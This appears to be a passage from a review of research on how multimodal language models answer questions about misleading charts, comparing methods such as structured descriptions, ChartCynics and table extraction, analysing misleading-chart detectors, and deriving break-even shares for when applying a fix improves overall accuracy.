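In 2026, Mahbub and colleagues published a method that uses two model calls. The first call turns the chart into a structured description modelled on Vega-Lite code. The description lists the type of mark, the data values, what each visual property represents, the properties and range of each axis, and whether the chart is flat or 3D. The second call takes this description, the original image, and the question. They kept the image in case the description left out information the model needed.

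Unlike the method with marked regions, this one uses a prompt with no instruction to look for deception. Mahbub and colleagues consider this more realistic, since people who ask about a chart rarely suspect deception. It also means nobody has to rewrite the prompt when a new trick appears. The template does include an optional field for visual warnings, where models noted problems such as inverted axes, so the prompt still contains a hint.

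The method lowered the Deception Score, the average extra error on misleading charts, for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Image only | Image and description | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 | −76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 | −49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 | −46% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 | −41% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.561 | 0.339 | −40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 | −35% |
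| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 | −25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.513 | −20% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 | +10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 | +24% |

The percentages exaggerate changes from low starting values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall of 76% is a total of 60 steps on the seven-point answer scale over 800 pairs of charts, while GPT-4o's fall of 49% is about 198 steps. The increases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-2B are about 20 steps each and could be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error.

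It breaks down the results by misleader for only two models:

| Misleader | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 → 1.35 | 2.11 → 0.95 |
| Unsuitable chart type | 0.50 → 0.24 | 1.80 → 1.01 |
| Bubbles scaled by radius | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| Misleading map colours | 0.41 → −0.07 | 0.16 → −0.02 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Dual axis | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.08 → −0.14 |
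| 3D projection | 0.03 → 0.02 | −0.01 → 0.06 |
| Distorted aspect ratio | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.11 |

For Qwen3-VL-32B, nearly all of the improvement came from inverted axes and unsuitable chart types, and its score on truncated axes doubled. GPT-4o improved more evenly, but inverted axes still cause most of its remaining extra error. If reading a trend backwards typically adds four steps to the error, GPT-4o's score of 1.35 on inverted axes means that it still reverses about a third of the trends.

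The negative scores mean that the model made larger errors on ordinary charts than on misleading ones. A good description could make the errors equal, but there is no obvious reason for it to make misleading charts easier than ordinary ones. The scores may be due to chance, or the descriptions may have caused new mistakes on the ordinary charts.

The published results can't settle this, because the tables in Mahbub and colleagues don't give the error on ordinary charts separately. New mistakes on ordinary charts are a concern, since two of the 2024 models gave 12 and eight fewer correct answers on those charts when an extracted table was added to the image. The benchmark, prompts and code are public, so someone else could rerun the test and report both errors.

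### ChartCynics

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a system called ChartCynics. One path inspects the chart's design, a second reads its text and numbers, and a final step resolves any conflict between the two.

1. A detection model finds the title, the legend and the two axes. The system cuts each of them out as a high-resolution crop, with a margin so that no labels are lost.
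2. A model inspects the crops for known misleaders without receiving the question or the answer options. It writes a diagnosis, such as that the vertical axis starts at 15,000, and an instruction, such as to ignore the heights of the bars and read the tick values.
3. LlamaParse, a document-reading service running on GPT-4o, writes out the chart's text and numbers.
4. A model receives both results and the question. It repeats the instruction, matches the numbers to the items in the question, names the misleader and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Finally, it explains why the answer that the drawing suggests is wrong.

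Withholding the question in the second step is meant to keep an early answer from biasing the evidence the model reports. A model given the question "Did sales double?" might infer from the bars that they did, and then describe the axis in a way that fits that answer.

The paper uses the Florida gun-deaths chart to show what each step contributes. The text reader returns numbers such as 873, 2005 and 721, without showing which are data and which belong to an axis. The axis inspection shows that the vertical axis is inverted. From both, the final model can work out that a line going down the page means a rise in deaths, and the numbers confirm it.

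The last step also has rules about which evidence to trust. The model trusts values printed on the chart most. If the chart has only axis ticks, the model treats the extracted numbers as imprecise and relies more on the diagnosis. It also checks whether the categories are in a misleading order and whether the last period is incomplete, and it may answer "cannot be inferred". These rules target faults that remain even when the table is correct, such as odd item order, which table-based question answering does not correct.

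It isn't clear whether ChartCynics still gives the model the chart image in the last step. The formula for the final answer includes the results of the two paths, the question and the list of misleaders, but not the image. If the formula is complete, ChartCynics keeps the image for the inspection and removes it before the decision.

The system doesn't require any training. On the 305 test questions from Misleading ChartQA and the 110 collected charts, the untrained version changed the scores as follows:

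| Model | Correct | Trap answers | Other errors | Correct, collected charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.57% → 60.66% | 40.00% → 24.26% | 14.43% → 15.08% | 35.45% → 47.47% |
| o4-mini | 55.08% → 71.80% | 34.43% → 18.69% | 10.49% → 9.51% | 69.09% → 79.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.21% → 71.67% | 20.98% → 13.67% | 11.80% → 14.67% | 62.73% → 75.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.49% → 81.31% | 19.34% → 9.51% | 10.16% → 9.18% | 68.18% → 86.36% |

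Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 33 more of the 305 questions correctly, almost entirely because it gave 30 fewer trap answers. It scored 81.31%, well above any model's unaided score in the same tests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, answering from the table or redrawing the chart had mostly replaced trap answers with other errors, whereas ChartCynics removed 48 trap answers and added only two other errors.

Two of the scores appear to leave out some questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71.67% matches 215 correct answers out of 300, and Qwen3-VL-8B's 47.47% on the collected charts matches 47 out of 99. The paper doesn't mention missing answers. Counting them all as wrong would lower the two scores to 70.5% and 42.7%, and would reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on Misleading ChartQA to ten questions.

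### Which baseline?

The size of Qwen3-VL-8B's gain depends on which of two unaided scores is right. The main results give 45.57%, but the experiment that adds the parts of ChartCynics one at a time starts from 52.13%:

| What Qwen3-VL-8B works from | Correct | Trap answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 52.13% | 27.21% | 20.66% |
| Image and crops | 57.38% | 27.21% | 15.41% |
| Full method, untrained | 60.66% | 24.26% | 15.08% |

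Measured from 45.57%, the method adds 46 correct answers. Measured from 52.13%, it adds 26, which is still probably more than chance.

The choice of baseline also affects the explanation of how the method works. The gain over the lower baseline comes entirely from fewer trap answers, but compared with the higher baseline, trap answers fall by only nine and other errors by 17. The crops alone account for 16 of the 26 extra correct answers and don't change the number of trap answers. By these counts, ChartCynics helps this model mainly by making small text easier to read. Zhang and colleagues instead credit it with suppressing deception, and the main results support their explanation.

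The result for the small model Qwen3-VL-8B also depends on GPT-4o, which reads the chart's text for it. Anyone who wants to run the method entirely on an open model would need to replace GPT-4o and test the system again.

Qwen3-VL-8B reached 74.43% on Misleading ChartQA after researchers trained it on 2,619 questions from the same dataset, so this isn't an inference-time method. The training and test sets both contain variations on about 60 original questions, so the model may partly have learned those. Zhang and colleagues point out that the trained model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro unaided. With the method that needs no training, however, Gemini scores almost seven points higher than the trained model.

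### Does ChartCynics harm ordinary charts?

A system designed to detect misleading charts might also treat sound charts as misleading. Zhang and colleagues claim that theirs doesn't, and that it even improves the reading of ordinary charts. In their test on 122 ordinary charts, the untrained version answered 115 questions correctly (94.26%), compared with 108 (88.52%) for ChartMoE, a model specialised in charts.

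The comparison can't support the claim because it changes both the model and the method. Measuring the effect of ChartCynics requires the same model's score with and without it, and the paper doesn't report the score without it. The method lowered the score by four if the model alone would have answered 119 questions correctly, but raised it by five if the model would have answered 110. Both are plausible, since leading models now answer over 90% of the questions correctly on some tests of ordinary charts. The paper also doesn't specify which model ran inside ChartCynics for these results.

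A system that rejected every chart as suspicious couldn't score 94.26%, and at most seven answers could have been wrong because of excessive distrust. But a loss of even a few points matters if most of the charts that people submit are ordinary. The test that would measure this loss is missing, though it only requires running the same model on the same 122 charts without the method.

### Why did the later methods gain?

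The three 2024 models scored no better than chance on misleading charts when unaided, so they may have been unable to use any extra text. The later methods mostly ran on stronger models. Mahbub and colleagues also think stronger models benefit more, because they extract the data more accurately and use it better. When Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with a description, it had sometimes noted the misleader correctly but ignored it, much like the 2024 models.

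But a model's strength can't fully explain how much it gains. Qwen3-VL-4B gained more from the description than the 8B version did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse despite starting with one of the lowest Deception Scores. With ChartCynics, o4-mini gained more than either Gemini model on Misleading ChartQA but less than both on the collected charts, so those tests don't establish whether strength explains the gains.

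Richer descriptions are a less convincing explanation. A table with the axes contains most of the same information as the structured description, and it failed on all three models. The description adds a statement of how the chart encodes its data and sometimes a note that an axis is inverted, but the warning included a similar note and also failed. A model may need the values and the note together, which Tonglet and colleagues didn't test. The instruction in ChartCynics goes further than the description or the warning because it includes how to read the chart despite the misleader.

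The amount of written reasoning may matter more. The 2024 models had to reply with only a final answer, whereas ChartCynics makes the model write out five steps, ending with an argument against the trap. Reasoning alone had helped InternVL2.5-8B on misleading charts, but it increased trap answers in some of the models Chen and colleagues tested. The content of the steps therefore probably matters too.

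Neither 2026 paper separates these explanations. Mahbub and colleagues compare two model calls with one, so some of the improvement could come from the extra call rather than the description. A control would use the first call for something else, such as a free-form summary of the chart. A test of ChartCynics would need a version in which the model reasons at the same length from the image alone.

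The simplest experiment would be to repeat the four failed additions on a current model, asking once for only a final answer and once for written reasoning, on both misleading and ordinary charts. If a plain table beside the image now helps as much as ChartCynics, there is little reason to use its cropping, text reader and extra model calls.

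## Deciding when to apply a fix

A fix that helps on misleading charts but hurts on ordinary ones is worth using only if enough of the charts are misleading. A short calculation gives the minimum proportion.

### The break-even share

Let p be the share of misleading charts among all the charts that a system receives. Suppose a fix adds g points of accuracy on misleading charts and costs c points on ordinary ones. Applying it to every chart changes overall accuracy by:

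p·g − (1 − p)·c

This is zero when p = c ÷ (g + c), the break-even share. Below that share, the fix does more harm than good. The values of g and c come from accuracy scores that Tonglet and colleagues published for three open models from 2024. The break-even shares are calculated from those scores and aren't results of their study.

| Model | Table alone: gain, loss | Break-even share | Redrawing: gain, loss | Break-even share |
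|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 20.3, 4.9 | 19% | 2.1, 4.9 | 70% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 19.6, 7.3 | 27% | 9.8, 2.4 | 20% |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 15.4, 8.9 | 37% | 14.7, 3.3 | 18% |

If one chart in ten is misleading, answering every question from the table lowers overall accuracy by 2.4 points for InternVL2.5-8B (0.1 × 20.3 − 0.9 × 4.9 = −2.4) and by 6.5 points for Ovis1.6-9B. Which fix is better can also depend on the share of charts that are misleading. For Qwen2VL-7B, redrawing the chart starts to improve overall accuracy at a lower share than using the table does, but the table gives higher accuracy once more than a third of the charts are misleading.

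Some models have no break-even share. ChartGemma gained on both kinds of chart when a text-only model answered from its tables, so the fix always helps it. GPT-5-mini lost on both, so the fix never helps it, although the text-only model answering in its place was much weaker.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that a system will receive the same mix of misleaders and the same kinds of question as in the test. Every question in the test concerned the distorted data, but a user might instead ask for the title of a chart with a truncated axis, and a fix wouldn't help answer that.

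The losses are also uncertain. InternVL2.5-8B's loss of 4.9 points is six questions out of 124. Its break-even share would be near 11% if it had lost three questions, and near a third if it had lost twelve.

The formula weights all errors equally. If an error on a misleading chart does w times as much harm as one on an ordinary chart, the break-even share falls to c ÷ (w·g + c). With w = 3, it is 7% for InternVL2.5-8B and 16% for Ovis1.6-9B. A weight of about 3 could be reasonable for a fact-checker who mainly wants to avoid repeating a false claim, but probably not for an analyst reading routine sales reports.

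### Adding a detector

A system can avoid most of the loss by applying the fix only where a detector flags the chart as misleading. Tonglet and colleagues suggest this, and add that a good detector could also choose the fix that suits the misleader. If the detector flags a share t of the misleading charts and wrongly flags a share f of the ordinary ones, accuracy changes by:

p·t·g − (1 − p)·f·c

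If p = 10%, t = 70% and f = 10%, InternVL2.5-8B gains about 1 point instead of losing 2.4. The values of t and f are illustrative, not measured. Even with a perfect detector, the model would gain only 2 points, because nine charts in ten have nothing to fix.

Applying the fix only to flagged charts helps overall if the share of those charts that really are misleading is above the same break-even share, c ÷ (g + c). For InternVL2.5-8B, about one in five flagged charts has to be misleading.

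The formula also assumes that the fix works as well on the flagged charts as on misleading charts in general. That may not hold if, for example, a detector is best at spotting charts with 3D effects, which are among the hardest to extract a table from.

### Measured detection rates

The largest open test of detectors is Misviz, which Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues released in August 2025. Its 2,604 real charts cover 12 misleaders. Most of the misleading charts come from a website that collects bad charts, and the rest come from Lo and colleagues' collection and a Reddit forum. The ordinary charts come from a separate forum for well-made charts. The team also used Matplotlib to draw 57,665 synthetic charts from Our World in Data tables, for training and further tests.

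They compared three kinds of detector:

- Multimodal language models received the chart and definitions of the 12 misleaders, with no training for the task.
- A rule-based checker tested the axis labels and tick positions, which a version of DePlot retrained on the synthetic charts had read from the image.
- Trained classifiers used a numerical summary of the image, either alone or with the extracted axes.

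The paper reports recall, which is t, and precision, the share of flags that are correct. It doesn't report f, but the rates below follow from the published scores and the share of misleading charts in the test set (1,441 of 2,077).

| Detector on real charts | Misleading charts flagged (t) | Ordinary charts flagged (f) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-o3 | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 60% |
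| Classifier with axes | 92% | 71% |
| InternVL3-78B | 68% | 72% |
| Rule-based checker | 20% | 27% |

The last two detectors flagged ordinary charts more often than misleading ones. Some of the others are weaker than they look from accuracy alone. The classifier was 72.8% accurate, but flagging every chart would score 69.4% on this test set.

GPT-o3 flags misleading charts with 86.6% precision, but on a test set where about 70% of the charts are misleading. If only 10% were, the same detection rates would make 24% of its flags correct. Applying the fix to every flagged chart would then still help InternVL2.5-8B overall, because it breaks even when 19% of flagged charts are misleading. It would hurt Qwen2VL-7B and Ovis1.6-9B, which break even at 27% and 37%.

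The rule-based checker did far better on the synthetic charts. It found only half of the misleading ones, but 98.7% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 1% of the ordinary charts. On real charts it failed because the retrained DePlot couldn't read axes in unfamiliar styles. A general model might read them better, since the older models that Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues checked copied the axes correctly for most charts. The Misviz experiments didn't test the rule-based checker with axes read by a general model.

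Of 30 GPT-4.1 errors examined on real charts, 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting a dual axis on charts that only had several lines. Another 10 came from misjudging the sizes of bars or slices.

The false-alarm rates may not carry over to other settings. Charts posted to a forum for well-made graphics are often elaborate, and plain bar charts from company reports might cause fewer false alarms. The labels are also debatable. Crowdworkers with PhDs labelled the misleaders in charts from the forum for badly made graphics, and they agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.53, where 1 is perfect).

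### Earlier detectors

Two 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest, but each found a problem that still affects detector design. In *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, Lo and Qu tested four models with nine prompts, raising the number of chart faults to look for from five to ten and then 21. As the list grew, the prompts and answers got longer and performance fell, so their last prompt split the checks over several conversation turns. The study had only 24 valid charts, so one false alarm would move f by about 4 points.

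Alexander, Nanda and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?*, asked about one fault at a time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4V each rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that a given fault was present in a chart posted on Twitter. The researchers scored the ratings by AUC, the probability that a chart with the fault gets a higher rating than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With a definition of each fault in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 0.875 for design faults overall, but the results for individual faults were uneven:

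| Design fault | GPT-4o's AUC |
|---|---|
| Dual axis | 0.970 |
| Values shown as area or volume | 0.873 |
| Inverted axis | 0.672 |
| Truncated axis | 0.645 |

GPT-4o did much worse on inverted and truncated axes, two of the misleaders that table extraction is meant to remove. Adding three examples to the definitions lowered its overall score for design faults to 0.702, so a longer prompt again did worse.

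An AUC doesn't give t and f, which depend on the rating threshold for flagging a chart. Asking separate questions also lets false alarms add up. If each of seven checks wrongly flags 5% of ordinary charts and the errors are independent, about 30% of ordinary charts will get at least one flag.

### Newer models on Twitter charts

*True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, April 2026) tested 16 models on 2,336 of the COVID-19 posts labelled by Lisnic and colleagues, half of them misleading. The models received the chart and its caption but no list of faults to check. The prompt included a warning that the chart might be misleading and contain distortions, which could have encouraged false alarms.

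Most models flagged nearly everything. Gemma 3 27B flagged 99.7% of the misleading posts and 99% of the ordinary ones. GPT-5.4, the newest commercial model in the test, flagged 86% and 67%. Llama 4 Maverick flagged fewer, at 50% and 29%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the Misviz results. The task is harder because many of the misleading posts combine a sound chart with a faulty argument, which a table wouldn't correct. GPT-5.4 may also have flagged real weaknesses that the original labels didn't count. But a user who pastes a post into a chat gets the same kind of response, and a model that flags two thirds of ordinary charts gives little guidance.

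Blasilli and Angelini also tried 130 charts from VisLies, a gallery of deceptive charts collected by visualisation researchers. GPT-5.4 flagged 92% of them, which they interpret as correct detection rather than indiscriminate flagging. The gallery has no ordinary charts, so the test can't distinguish the two. InternVL3.5 flagged only about 30% of the gallery, compared with 65% of the misleading posts, so a detector's t on one source of charts doesn't reliably predict its t on another.

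The next table combines these rates with the gains and losses from answering from the chart's data table alone, again assuming that 10% of charts are misleading. The figures are changes in overall accuracy, in percentage points.

| Detector | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fix every chart | −2.4 | −4.6 | −6.5 |
| Illustrative (70%, 10%) | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
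| Rule-based checker, synthetic charts | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| GPT-o3, Misviz | +0.4 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1, Misviz | +0.2 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Twitter | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Twitter | −1.2 | −2.7 | −4.0 |

When misleading charts are rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every case. The rule-based checker misses half of the misleading synthetic charts but still does better than GPT-o3, which catches 90% of the misleading real charts. The two rows come from different charts, so they show only which kind of error does more harm, not which detector is better.

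Using GPT-o3 to decide when an 8-billion-parameter model needs help is also odd, because anyone who can send every chart to a strong model could have that model answer the question instead. Even GPT-5-mini with no fix was more accurate on both kinds of chart than InternVL2.5-8B with the table.

### How common misleading charts are

The 70% share of misleading charts in Misviz reflects how the team assembled the dataset, so it doesn't measure how common such charts are. The Twitter posts are more useful for estimating that, because Lisnic and colleagues didn't select them for bad charts. Of their 9,958 posts, 2,373 (24%) had a design fault or a reasoning error. About 12% had a design fault, and only those might benefit from a fix to the chart.

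At 12%, answering from the table for every chart would lower accuracy for all three models. With GPT-o3's detection rates from Misviz, accuracy would rise by 0.8 points for InternVL2.5-8B, stay about the same for Qwen2VL-7B and still fall for Ovis1.6-9B.

Even that may be optimistic, because the faults on Twitter differ from those in the test that produced the gains. Alexander and colleagues counted 730 design faults among 5,984 of the same posts:

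| Misleader | Share of design faults on Twitter | Share of the 143 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Area or volume | 48% | 3% |
| Dual axis | 34% | 6% |
| Truncated axis | 8% | 15% |
| Inverted axis | 4% | 18% |

Truncated and inverted axes together appeared in no more than 1.5% of the posts. Dual axes were far more common, and InternVL2.5-8B extracted no correct tables from the test's eight dual-axis charts. The gain of 20.3 points could therefore be much smaller on charts like these.

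COVID-19 posts from 2020 and 2021 are also a narrow sample. They don't include company reports, scientific papers or advertising, and they don't show which charts people submit to a model. People may be more likely to ask about a chart that already looks suspicious, which would raise p.

An organisation can estimate its own p by hand-labelling a random sample of the charts it receives. If 10% of 200 sampled charts are misleading, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to rule out applying the fix to every chart, given the table results for any of the three models. A fact-checking desk that receives mostly disputed charts might find that 40% or more are misleading, and could then skip the detector.

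### Choosing a method

If a person or a detector has identified the misleader, the choice depends mainly on whether replacing the chart with a table would remove it and whether a model can extract that table.

| Misleader | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Truncated axis | Answer from the table, or redraw the data as bars |
| Inverted axis, uneven ticks | Read the ticks first, then check the extracted values against the chart |
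| Misrepresentation | Report the printed value and point out that the shape contradicts it |
| Dual axis, 3D effects, area encoding | Use printed values if there are any; otherwise ask for the data |
| Odd item order | Extract the table and sort the rows |
| Cherry-picking, missing normalisation | Ask for the missing data, or decline |

Automatically selecting a fix from such a list would often go wrong. Even GPT-o3, which had the best score in Misviz for naming the misleaders, named exactly the right ones for only 58.8% of the misleading charts. If a model misidentified an inverted axis, the chart could go to a step that only sorts rows.

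The chart type rules out some options. Redrawing is unsuitable for maps, and redrawing a line chart can truncate its axis again. Extraction is least reliable when the chart has no printed values.

Model strength matters at least as much. A table can do little harm if a model reads misleading charts no better than chance, especially if a model that reasons better answers from the table. A strong model should still get the question and the image, and an inspection of the axes like the one in ChartCynics is a more promising addition. Nobody has measured how much this inspection hurts results on ordinary charts, so c is unknown and the break-even share can't be calculated. Until someone measures it, users of a strong model should test the method on a sample of their own ordinary charts before applying it to every chart.

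When methods have similar accuracy, the number of model calls can be a reason to choose one over another. Answering from the image takes one call, answering from a table takes two, and redrawing the chart takes three. ChartCynics needs at least three, plus a separate model that finds the parts of the chart. The preparatory steps don't use the question, so a system can do them once per chart. Ten questions about one chart then take 11 calls with a table and 10 with the image.

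A detector adds a call for every chart, including those that need no fix. If 10% of charts were misleading, a detector with GPT-o3's rates would flag 37% of all charts, and each question would take 2.4 calls on average. Answering every question from a table takes only two calls, so a detector is worth using only if it gives more accurate answers than that.

### Asking for the data or declining

Getting the source data is better than any of these fixes because it avoids extraction errors and can supply the rows or population figures that the chart leaves out. A system inside a company can often look up the spreadsheet behind a chart, and a public chatbot can ask the user for a link to the source.

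If the data aren't available, declining to answer may be the best option. Suppose a wrong answer does h times as much harm as a right answer does good. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above h ÷ (1 + h). If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%, and InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on misleading charts is below that even with the table. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. On the 305 questions from Misleading ChartQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy is below that threshold unaided (70.49%) but above it with ChartCynics (81.31%).

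A flag alone isn't a good reason for the system to decline to answer, since three quarters of GPT-o3's flags would be false alarms if 10% of charts were misleading. Telling the user what the system found, for example that the axis starts at 15,000, is safer than calling the chart misleading, because the user can check the axis in a few seconds.

The system should also compare the difference the question asks about with the likely extraction error. If the chart prints no values and the difference is smaller than that error, as it could be for the two home-sales figures, the system should ask for the data.
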